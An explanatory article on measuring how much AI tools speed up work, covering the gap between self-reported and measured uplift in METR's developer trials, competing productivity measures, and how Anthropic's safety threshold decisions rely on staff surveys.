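# How Much AI Really Helps: Self-Reports, Measurements and the Safety Decisions That Rest on Them

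## What the gap is and why safety decisions rest on it

In a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Uplift is how much more work people get done, or how much faster they do it, with AI than without it. Self-reported uplift is the figure people give in a survey or interview. Measured uplift comes from comparing work done with AI to work done without it, preferably with AI use assigned at random. The perception gap is the difference between self-reported and measured uplift for the same people and work. This gap matters for safety because AI companies ask their own staff about uplift when they judge whether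 a model could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree.

Few studies can show a perception gap. METR knows of only one, its own 2025 trial, that used both a survey and a field experiment with the same people and the same metric. People also do not always overestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which programmers built a small web server 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at only about 35%.

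### Why nobody can observe their own uplift

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug with AI in 40 minutes. The uplift depends on how long the same programmer would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Timing the programmer on the same bug again wouldn't be a fair test, because they now know where it is, and a colleague who fixed it instead would have different skills.

Each task has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and an observer only ever sees one of them. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a laboratory, researchers can sometimes assume that two samples are so alike that one can stand in for the other. This assumption, usually called unit homogeneity (*Causal programming*, 2018), rarely holds for bugs and programmers.

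A person who reports uplift is therefore comparing something that happened with something imagined. Usually they did not time the part that happened either.

### The basic tools

A researcher can estimate for many tasks what nobody can observe for one. The economists Athey and Imbens, in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), explain why randomised trials have a special place here: the researcher knows exactly how each unit came to get the treatment or go without it. In METR's version, developers listed their tasks first, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Chance spreads hard and easy tasks over both conditions, so a difference in average time that is too large for luck points to the AI. The effect that Becker and colleagues estimated is

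(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

which gives −50% if tasks take half as long with AI and +100% if they take twice as long. It is an average. A result near zero is compatible with some people gaining a lot while others lose.

Repeating the same trial with other tasks would give a somewhat different number. A **confidence interval** expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated trials, usually 95%. For the 19% slowdown, the interval ran from 2% to 39%. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that developers returning from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both of these intervals include zero, so AI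 could have made no difference in either group. The results don't show that it made no difference, because the interval for the returning developers also includes a large speedup.

The follow-up had a worse problem, a **selection effect**, which is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those outside it. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound.

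Selection can distort surveys in the opposite direction. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, polled a broader group of staff in early 2026, their uplift estimates were lower than those in its earlier surveys of heavy users. If selection lowers a trial's result and raises a survey's, the two can differ widely even if nobody misjudged anything. This is why the definition of the perception gap requires the same people and the same work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds a difference of roughly 70 percentage points between the highest figures, from self-reports and vendors, and the lowest, from independent measurement. The review attributes the contrast between Anthropic's study of its own staff and METR's trial to the method of measurement alone, since both concerned models from 2025. That goes too far, because Anthropic's employees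 and the maintainers of large open-source projects do different work, and some of the difference in results may be real.

**Calibration** is how well people's estimates, or their stated confidence, match the truth. It can be good on one question and poor on a closely related one. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared predicted and actual times on simple mental tasks. Without AI, people predicted 99 seconds and the actual time was 93.7, a difference that could be chance. With AI, they predicted 43.3 seconds and the actual time was 86.2. So when people misjudge how much time AI saves, the error need not be in their estimate of the unaided time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), with 1,237 participants, found the same pattern, but no such bias when people imagined getting help from another person. These were forecasts about small tasks,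 though, and it is harder for a researcher to judge a past month of work.

A survey's headline figure also depends on the choice of average. Suppose five employees report that AI makes them 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 times as productive. The ordinary mean is 3.5, mostly because of the person who answered 10. The **median**, the middle answer, is 2. The **geometric mean**, which multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root, is about 2.6.

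The geometric mean suits multipliers because it leads to the same conclusion whether speeds or times are averaged. If one person finishes in half the time with AI and another takes twice as long, the arithmetic mean of their speeds (2 and 0.5) makes AI users seem 25% faster, while the arithmetic mean of their times (0.5 and 2) makes them seem to take 25% longer. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which indicates no overall change. METR adds that it is a sensible summary if people's errors are multiplicative, so that one person doubles the true figure where another halves it. It does not correct an error that everybody shares.

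### Percentage points and ratios

People often describe the perception gap in METR's trial as about 40 percentage points. Lobentanzer gives 43 because he uses developers' forecasts before each task (24% less time) rather than their estimates afterwards (20% less). He also expresses the forecast error as a ratio, with tasks taking about 56% longer than developers had expected. Only the ratio can be applied to a claim such as "AI makes us 4x as productive".

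Take a job that needs 100 minutes without AI, and read the 4x as a statement about speed.

| | Change in time | Minutes with AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR's developers believed | −20% | 80 | 1.25x |
| What METR measured | +19% | 119 | 0.84x |
| A claim of 4x | −75% | 25 | 4x |

The gap between the first two rows is 39 points, measured as shares of a task's original time. Correcting the 4x claim by the same amount means adding 39 minutes to the 25 minutes it implies for a 100-minute task, which gives 64 minutes, or about 1.6x. Subtracting 0.39 from 4 to get 3.6x would mix units, because the 4 is a multiple of speed. Adding 39 minutes to a claim of infinite speed, which implies zero minutes, gives about 2.6x. Correcting by a fixed number of points therefore assumes that no team can be more than about 2.6 times as fast, whatever it reports.

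The developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (119 ÷ 80), and dividing 4x by that gives 2.7x. The confidence interval on the slowdown alone would allow anything from 2.3x to 3.1x, and the error of 16 programmers using early-2025 tools may not apply to other people using later ones. The division is therefore only an example of how to carry a gap from one scale to another, not an estimate of anyone's real uplift.

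Everyday wording can also confuse time saved with speed gained, though this is a smaller problem. Taking 20% less time means working 25% faster. Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote that they use "speedup" loosely to mean a change in time, when it properly refers to a rate.

### How staff judgement took over from tests

Anthropic's safety policy sets an AI research threshold, a level of automated or accelerated AI research at which the company must provide stronger safeguards or a fuller argument that the risk is acceptable. In early 2026, a model would have reached the relevant level if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. To show that a model fell short of this level, Anthropic relied on automated research tasks, such as speeding up low-level code or training a small model more efficiently.

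Such tasks can rule out that a model could replace a researcher, but only while the model fails them, since a replacement would have to do the routine parts of the job. A model that passes might still be very bad at the rest of the job, so its success doesn't show whether it could replace the researcher.

Then models began to pass these tests. On the code-speeding task, Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental set of supporting tools. It also scored 0.61 on a separate suite of research tasks, just above the rule-out cutoff of 0.60. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release, that the tests were "no longer useful as rule-out evidence". It based its decision that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff, along with impressions of how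 the model handled long and complex work.

Anthropic relied even more on judgement for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model crossed the rule-out lines on all but one of the tests. Anthropic's main stated reason for thinking the model was below the threshold, which had been reworded by then, was that employees used it every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company called this an informed decision whose basis was hard to make clear to outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic still described a newer model, Claude Opus 5, as "not close to substituting for" its researchers and engineers.

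Harder tests would help, and Anthropic has said that it may build some. But the weaknesses that staff now report, such as poor handling of ambiguous week-long projects and a lack of research taste, are hard to test with automatically scored tasks. Trials are also difficult, because the more useful AI becomes, the more it costs to get people to work without it. Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one on a model that nobody outside has used. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety research group, argues that accurately capturing the views of staff and managers is currently among the best ways to assess uplift inside an AI company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on outside evidence for that conclusion and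 doubted that people answer questions about AI's effect on their own work in a calibrated way.

### Errors in both directions

Inflated reports can raise a false alarm. Anthropic's technical staff reported a geometric mean uplift of about 4x from Mythos Preview. If AI were as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, the Redwood Research essay would shorten its expected wait for a milestone called Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. The essay's own guess for that speedup was about 1.55x. A company or government that took the 4x literally might bring in costly measures years too early.

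Overrating AI's help can also lead teams to hand over too much work and gives them less reason to check it closely. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that was evaluating the model. Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, but warned that teams doing this may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In the early weeks with Opus 4.6's successor, Mythos Preview, employees credited the new model with several major research contributions of its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution proved real but smaller than they had thought, or different in kind.

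Discounting every self-report can hide a real acceleration. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they answered more accurately because they knew about the 2025 trial, but it says they may instead have overcorrected. The trial's result was also going out of date by then. In February 2026, METR thought developers were probably getting more speed from AI than a year earlier, though it could not tell how much more.

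Discounting staff estimates too heavily is more dangerous when the true speedup is large. The Redwood Research essay estimates that a true fourfold speedup of all staff would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's own conversion is much less alarming, but a reader who dismissed a true 4x as the usual exaggeration could miss the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. Staff can also err downwards. METR pointed out that the Opus 4.6 survey asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see", wording that could lead people to understate what the model can do. If it did, discounting their answers for optimism would make the error larger.

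## Choosing which kind of help to measure

An employee who says "AI makes me three times as productive" could mean several things, and the correct figure for the same person in the same week can vary widely depending on which one they mean.

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 20 on experiments that AI does not help with and 20 using AI to produce scripts and dashboards that would take 100 hours by hand. Before AI, the researcher divided the week in the same way and finished a fifth as many scripts and dashboards. In this example, the first 20 hours' worth of work by hand is as valuable per hour as the experiments, and the other 80 hours' worth is a fifth as valuable per hour.

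Without AI, this week's work would take 20 + 100 = 120 hours, so the **speed multiplier** is 120 ÷ 40 = 3x. The work is worth 20 + 20 + (80 × 0.2) = 56, compared with 40 for a week without AI, so the **value multiplier** is 1.4x. Both figures are right. The table adds four other common measures, with a question to ask for each one. Some of the wording adapts questions from METR's 2026 survey and definitions from the Redwood Research essay.

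| Measure | Question | Answer for this researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks | How long did a typical week's work take you before AI, and how long would the same work take with it? | 40 ÷ 24 = 1.67x |
| Speed multiplier (tasks done now) | How long would everything you did last week have taken without AI? | 120 ÷ 40 = 3x |
| Value multiplier | How valuable was last week's output, compared with what you would have produced in the same hours without AI? | 56 ÷ 40 = 1.4x |
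| Serial labour acceleration | If all staff lost AI but worked faster at everything, how much faster would they have to be to stay as useful? | 1.4x, if colleagues are in the same position |
| Parallel labour acceleration | If all staff lost AI, how many times as many equally skilled people would the company need? | 1.4x or more |
| Share of work done by AI | Of the hours last week's output would have taken by hand, what share did AI cover? | 100 ÷ 120 = 83% |

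The 1.4x for serial labour acceleration assumes that faster researchers would spend their extra time on experiments as useful as the current ones. If good experiments were running out, the figure would be higher. The parallel figure is usually higher than the serial one because extra people have to coordinate and some work can't be split. If ten times the staff were only as useful as the current staff working 2.5 times as fast, a company could describe the same help as 10x or 2.5x.

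The Redwood Research essay warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than everyone working ten times as fast. Likewise, if AI did 83% of the work, the researcher isn't necessarily six times as productive, even though only a sixth of the work is left.

Asking only about AI-assisted work would give another answer, 5x in this case. METR (2026) asked its own staff this kind of question when it studied transcripts of their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The answer doesn't carry over to the whole day. In METR's example, a person who is four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall.

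### The shift towards cheap tasks

The difference between 3x and 1.4x comes from scripts that the researcher would not have written by hand. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People would start buying many things made of gold. Someone who then spent 1% of their income on gold would have needed about twice that income to buy everything they now buy at the old gold price. But they would not be twice as well off, because steel or bronze would have done nearly as well.

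METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Even a few hours of such work can greatly raise the speed multiplier. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. By METR's arithmetic, that alone makes the week's speed multiplier at least 3.9x. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that there is no upper limit to this distortion. One of them began building personal apps when Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt. Months of work shrank to minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

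In the transcript study, METR looked at eight finished code changes by one staff member and found that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. The sample is tiny, but an internal Anthropic survey also estimated that 27% of Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened.

Such work isn't always trivial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. The fixes were probably valuable, but presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time, since otherwise someone would have started on them earlier.

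How people choose to spend their time also implies a minimum value for the work they do with AI. In the example, an hour with AI produces scripts that would take five hours by hand. At a fifth of the usual value, they are worth as much as an hour of experiments. If they were worth less, the researcher should run more experiments instead, so 1.4x is the lowest value multiplier consistent with a sensible use of time. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, applies the same reasoning to code that METR staff would never write by hand, such as a tool for visualising a project's dependencies. Most of them get less than a 25-fold speedup on this code, so each hour's worth of it, measured by how long it would take by hand, should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of the code they would otherwise have written. But the note also says that people may write code because it has become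 fun, in which case it could be worth less than this minimum. If the extra scripts in the example were worthless, the value multiplier would be 1x and the speed multiplier would still be 3x.

### When speed can put bounds on value

Since value is hard to measure, it would help if the two speed measures at least bracketed it. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, argues that under some simplifying assumptions they do:

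speed on old tasks ≤ value multiplier ≤ speed on new tasks.

Measuring speed on old tasks leaves out the benefit of moving towards work that AI has made quicker. The speed multiplier, which measures speed on new tasks, counts extras that take little time with AI as if they were worth all the hours they would take by hand.

The researcher in the example breaks the lower bound, because the speedup on old tasks is 1.67x but the increase in value is only 1.4x. Cunningham and Whitfill prove the inequality for constant returns, where doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, but in the example scripts become much less useful after the first 20 hours' worth. The proof also holds only if people divide their time in the best possible way, which they can't do if they misjudge where AI helps them. METR says such errors could even reverse the order of the measures.

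METR's note includes a case with the same speeds as the example. An engineer spends half the day on documents, which AI doesn't speed up, and half on code changes, which it makes five times as fast. Speed is again 1.67x on old tasks and 3x on new tasks, and the engineer's timesheets would look the same as the researcher's. But METR assumes that the engineer's output is worth the square root of documents times code changes, so extra code loses value more gradually, and the value multiplier is 2.24x.

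More detailed time records would not fully solve this. Cunningham shows how to use a standard economic model to calculate, from people's time shares before and after AI, how well one kind of work substitutes for another, and from that the gain in output. Both workers here split their time evenly before and after, so the model would give 2.24x for both. Cunningham warns that the model is less reliable when the time savings are large. He also suggests a more direct approach, which is to have people list their tasks and mark the ones they would do without AI.

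### Matching the measure to the decision

**Speed on old tasks** suits questions about a fixed plan, such as how much sooner a company could finish a set of experiments it has already designed. People can remember doing these tasks without AI, and researchers can assign them in a trial. But the list of tasks goes out of date as AI makes new kinds of work possible.

**The speed multiplier** is easier to check, because staff can look at what they did last week and researchers can study the transcripts. METR treats time savings from transcripts as a "soft upper bound" on the increase in productivity. A low figure is therefore some evidence against a dramatic acceleration, but a high figure doesn't show that one is under way. The bound is soft partly because AI may let people do more valuable work that they couldn't have done without it. The speed multiplier also gives an idea of how much labour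 it would take to redo the work by hand, which helps in deciding how to check that work.

The **value multiplier** comes closest to measuring how much more each employee contributes to AI research, which is why METR prefers it. But METR also finds it more opaque and harder for people to think about. The multiplier also leaves out changes in how a company is organised and any research that AI does on its own.

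**Serial labour acceleration** covers the whole company and is the quantity that models of AI progress take as an input. A reader of the Redwood Research essay pointed out that faster staff without AI would still write less code than today's staff do with it, because writing code by hand would still be relatively slow, and they would spend the time on other things. Anyone estimating the acceleration therefore has to compare two different mixes of work.

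Predictions that small companies will do the work of large ones are claims about **parallel labour acceleration**. Anthropic makes such a claim when it writes that companies with 100 staff are increasingly able to match the output of companies ten times their size. This kind of acceleration could affect who controls AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people with few checks on them could end up deciding whether to build dangerous systems.

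**The share of work done by AI** is easy to count, at least for code, but the figure depends on what counts as code. Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026 to Claude, while its leaders have given figures of 90% or more that include scripts and experiments. Such shares are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work. They are more useful for judging how much AI-written work needs review and whether people can keep up. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck.

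Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough. They recommend staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks to find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Trials could also be used for this, but they would take more effort. To track oversight, they would start by measuring how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions.

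### From lines of code to research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa tries to work out what it implies for a researcher's total output, using a common economic model in which

gain in research output = (gain in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI).

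If coding took half of researchers' time, the gain is √8, or about 2.8x. This assumes that AI helps only with code and that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The gain barely changes if coding and other research work are moderately good or moderately poor substitutes. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the gain falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

Kwa's estimate would be even lower if AI made code wordier. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83 lowers the estimate to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5x, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

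The same formula would give √5, or 2.24x, for the researcher in the example, because script output rose fivefold and scripts took half the week. The true figure is 1.4x. Kwa lists barely useful code among the reasons his estimate could be too high, and there is no public figure for how much of that code Anthropic's engineers write.

### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

The researcher can report 3x and an evaluator can find 1.4x without either misjudging anything, because they are measuring different kinds of help. The difference would still look like a perception gap of more than a factor of two. METR's survey found a similar difference, with a median answer of 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected an even larger difference.

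METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff are thinking of speed on their present tasks when they report their uplift. That could explain part of the gap between the 4x they reported for Mythos Preview and the Redwood Research essay's guess of 1.55x for serial labour acceleration, but probably not all of it. Anthropic describes the 4x as a gain in output on the kinds of projects staff "would have been working on regardless", which excludes entirely new projects but not optional extras within the old ones. Dividing 4x by the ratio of speed to value in METR's survey would give roughly 1.9x to 2.7x, still above 1.55x. Staff may also have overestimated their uplift, but the 1.55x is a low-confidence guess, too uncertain to establish that they did.

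METR's first trial, in 2025, gives a cleaner comparison. METR saw no sign that people changed their tasks because of AI, so the change in speed was probably close to the change in value. Developers and researchers were also both referring to time spent on the same set of tasks, so different definitions can't explain the 39-point gap in that trial. In the later trial, some developers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks with AI agents, so the time differences may not reflect differences in value.

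## Running a trial that records both belief and result

The order of the steps matters when copying METR's early-2025 trial or judging a similar one, because some steps only work if they come before random assignment.

### The procedure

Becker and colleagues wanted to observe experienced people doing their normal work. They recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The 16 developers in the final data had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid $150 an hour, gave a short training session, and provided most of the developers with Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI. The trial then followed these steps:

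1. The developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and where possible split large ones into pieces of two hours or less.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. METR assigned each task at random. On "AI allowed" tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. On the others, they could not use generative AI.
4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually recorded the screen, and reported the active time spent before and after a colleague reviewed the code.
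5. At the end, the developer estimated in an exit survey how much AI had changed the time the tasks took.

The list came first so that AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier studies counted lines of code or finished code changes, but AI can raise both without making anyone more productive, for example if the code is wordier or developers split one change into several. METR paid developers by the hour for a similar reason, since a bonus for each finished task would have encouraged them to split tasks or lower their standards.

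Developers also had to make their forecasts before the random assignment, because METR used the forecasts both as a record of belief and as a measure of each task's difficulty. A developer who already knew that AI was not allowed for a task might have forecast a different time.

The exit survey is the weakest step in METR's trial. Developers had forecast times for each task, but afterwards they gave a single number for the whole study. METR asked how much AI had changed the time their tasks took, but required the answer as a speed, with 2 for twice as fast and 0.5 for twice as slow. Anyone who entered 0.8 to mean 20% less time would have reported a slowdown by mistake. METR also held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after the last task, so some developers had to recall work from weeks earlier. A new trial could avoid both problems by having developers estimate, right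 after each AI-assisted task, how many minutes it would have taken without AI.

### From recorded times to a 19% slowdown

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they were also slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Adjusting for that difference by dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, or a slowdown of 22%.

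METR made a more careful version of this correction with a regression, which fits one equation to all the tasks at once:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, α sets a baseline, and δ describes how actual times rise with forecast times. The effect of AI is β, the average difference in log time between the two conditions for tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, this effect is a percentage change in time, so an increase from 20 to 24 minutes counts as much as one from 100 to 120.

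Raising e to the power β turns the difference back into a ratio of times. A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 is 1.19. The published confidence interval implies a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in β, of about 0.079. The interval is then

e^(0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.079) = 1.02 to 1.39,

or 2% to 39% more time.

The times in this equation were self-reported, so METR checked them against screen recordings. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recorded time and 24% by reported time.

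Another 27 tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so METR filled in the average time developers spent on changes after review. When it tried extreme assumptions instead, adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one condition and nothing in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

### How far off the beliefs were

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them more money for more accurate predictions. The table's last column divides the measured time (1.19 times the unaided time) by the time each group expected or believed.

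| Group | Expected or believed change in time | Measured time ÷ believed time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.6 |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 1.5 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.9 |
| Economists | −38.7% | 1.9 |

The experts were further off than the developers, even though METR had given them details of the study and the projects. The developers hardly changed their minds after dozens of hours of work.

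The evidence for the perception gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Even if AI lengthened tasks by only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, they still took about 1.3 times as long as developers believed (1.02 ÷ 0.80). This calculation treats the 20% time saving that developers reported as exact, although it is an average of only 16 answers. Still, someone who doubts that AI slowed these developers down has good reason to doubt their estimates too.

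The developers were much better at judging how long tasks would take relative to each other. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They also had some idea of where AI would help. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast savings grew, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast savings of at least a third. A team could therefore use such forecasts to choose which tasks to give to AI, even if it did not trust the size of the predicted savings.

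### Why the tasks took longer

Developers were free to work without AI on any task, so they could have avoided the slowdown if they had noticed it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including over-optimism, which may have led developers to keep using AI where it did not help.

Two others concerned what the developers knew. They had so much experience with their projects that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks they had often done before. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that the model had no information showing that a particular line of code had to stay so that older data would still work.

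The last two concerned the AI's performance. Developers said it performed poorly on large, complex projects, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and starting again by hand.

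METR warns that the evidence for each explanation is only suggestive. The trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably, and some of the evidence comes from what developers said in interviews.

METR labelled what developers were doing in the screen recordings, to within about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours of video from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and were idle for a somewhat larger share. They also spent time writing prompts, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

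If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 13% of the 119 minutes is about 15 minutes. This is only a rough guide to how much time using AI takes up, because METR labelled shorter recordings first and longer tasks may have gone differently.

Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and METR doubts that they did so only because they misjudged their speed. One said that tasks "felt like less effort" with AI, though another noticed no difference. Work that feels easier may also seem faster, which could help explain the perception gap.

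### Objections to the first trial

**The sample was small.** The trial had sixteen developers, and METR did not choose them at random. It recruited partly through its own professional networks and picked about 20 people from 51 who had expressed interest. The number of tasks matters too, because each developer did some with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. METR also tried methods that allow for similarities between tasks by the same person. Most gave similar confidence intervals, but one that repeatedly resampled both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider one, which is a reason for caution when the interval starts at only 2%. METR estimated a slowdown for 75% of the developers, so a quarter may have gained.

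**The tools are out of date.** Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, mainly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models available at the time, so a poor choice of tools doesn't explain the slowdown. But METR never claimed that the slowdown would last, and said that more reliable or faster AI could speed up the same people on the same projects. Far stronger models are in use by late 2026, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to anyone's present uplift.

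**The developers had little practice with Cursor.** Only 44% had used it before, though 93% had used AI language models. METR replied that prior experience with Cursor made no clear difference, and that leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer did not change the result much. Developers also showed no visible improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

The data beyond 50 hours of Cursor use came from one developer, who was faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down. Including them changes the estimated effect of AI for the most experienced users from about 25% less time to roughly no change. METR can therefore say that a few dozen hours of practice did not help, but it has almost no evidence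 about people who have used such tools for hundreds of hours.

**The developers knew their code unusually well.** METR counts this among the likely causes of the slowdown, and says the result is compatible with large speedups on new, small projects or in unfamiliar code. The developers' familiarity with their code limits what the trial can show about other kinds of work, but it doesn't make the estimate wrong for those who took part.

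Taking part in a study could also have changed how people worked. Several developers said they had sometimes used AI more than was useful because of the experiment, but METR found no clear difference in slowdown between those who used AI as normal and the rest. Developers also used AI in 3 of 54 recorded tasks where METR had disallowed it, and chose not to use it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Both make the two conditions more alike, which should make any effect of AI look smaller.

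AI may also have led developers to do more work on each task, which could explain the extra time. With AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour that the task was expected to take, though this difference could be due to chance. But developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it had not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

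### Why the second trial broke down

The second trial began in August 2025 and used the same basic design with more people and newer tools. It included 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, and it covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a task over many steps without constant instructions.

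The design depends on people being willing to do about half of their tasks without AI. After the first trial, one developer said they would probably not take part again for this reason. In the second trial, this reluctance became common enough to undermine the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

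METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. People whose time is worth more than $50 an hour lose out on every extra hour they spend working without AI, and the loss grows as AI gets better. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the reluctance, but that lower pay probably contributed. Because the tools and the pay changed together, METR cannot tell from the trial how much each mattered.

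Although 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks, METR believes that the problem affected only a minority of tasks. Even a few withheld tasks can distort the estimate, though. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 19 of them and by 90% on the last. A regression on log times, like the one in the first trial, would give an average saving of about 19%. If the developer withholds the last task, the estimate falls to 10%.

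Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit.

Timing also became harder. Suppose a developer gives a task to an agent, spends an hour on unrelated work while it runs, and then checks the result for ten minutes. The task took ten minutes of the developer's attention but 70 minutes from start to finish. If some developers report the first figure and others the second, the average has no clear meaning, and AI could look better or worse than it is. Differences in the finished work could also skew the result either way, since some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had used AI.

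The trial estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, equivalent to speed multipliers of about 1.2x and 1.04x. METR (2026) considers these probable lower bounds because of the missing people and tasks. Confidence intervals do not cover this kind of error because they allow for chance differences between the tasks in the trial, but not for tasks that developers never submitted.

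Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned that people were already citing the 18% as proof of a productivity boost. Citing the 4% as proof that AI barely helps would be just as wrong.

The data are still informative about the tasks that developers did submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so the forecasts again gave some indication of where AI would help most. The developer with the largest estimated gain had a speedup of 25%, much smaller than the very high speedups that some participants reported. But the reanalysis cannot recover the tasks and developers missing from the trial, so it doesn't show that those reports were false.

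### Choosing a design for the next trial

METR has proposed several replacements, including three new kinds of experiment. Each deals with part of the selection problem and makes something else worse.

In a fixed-task trial, the researcher sets the task and participants do it either with or without AI. Participants can't withhold the tasks where AI would help most, and their work is easier to compare. But people may still refuse to join if they might have to work without AI, and the tasks are less realistic. In the first trial, AI did less harm on unfamiliar work, so a set task in unfamiliar code could overstate how much AI helps people with the code they know best.

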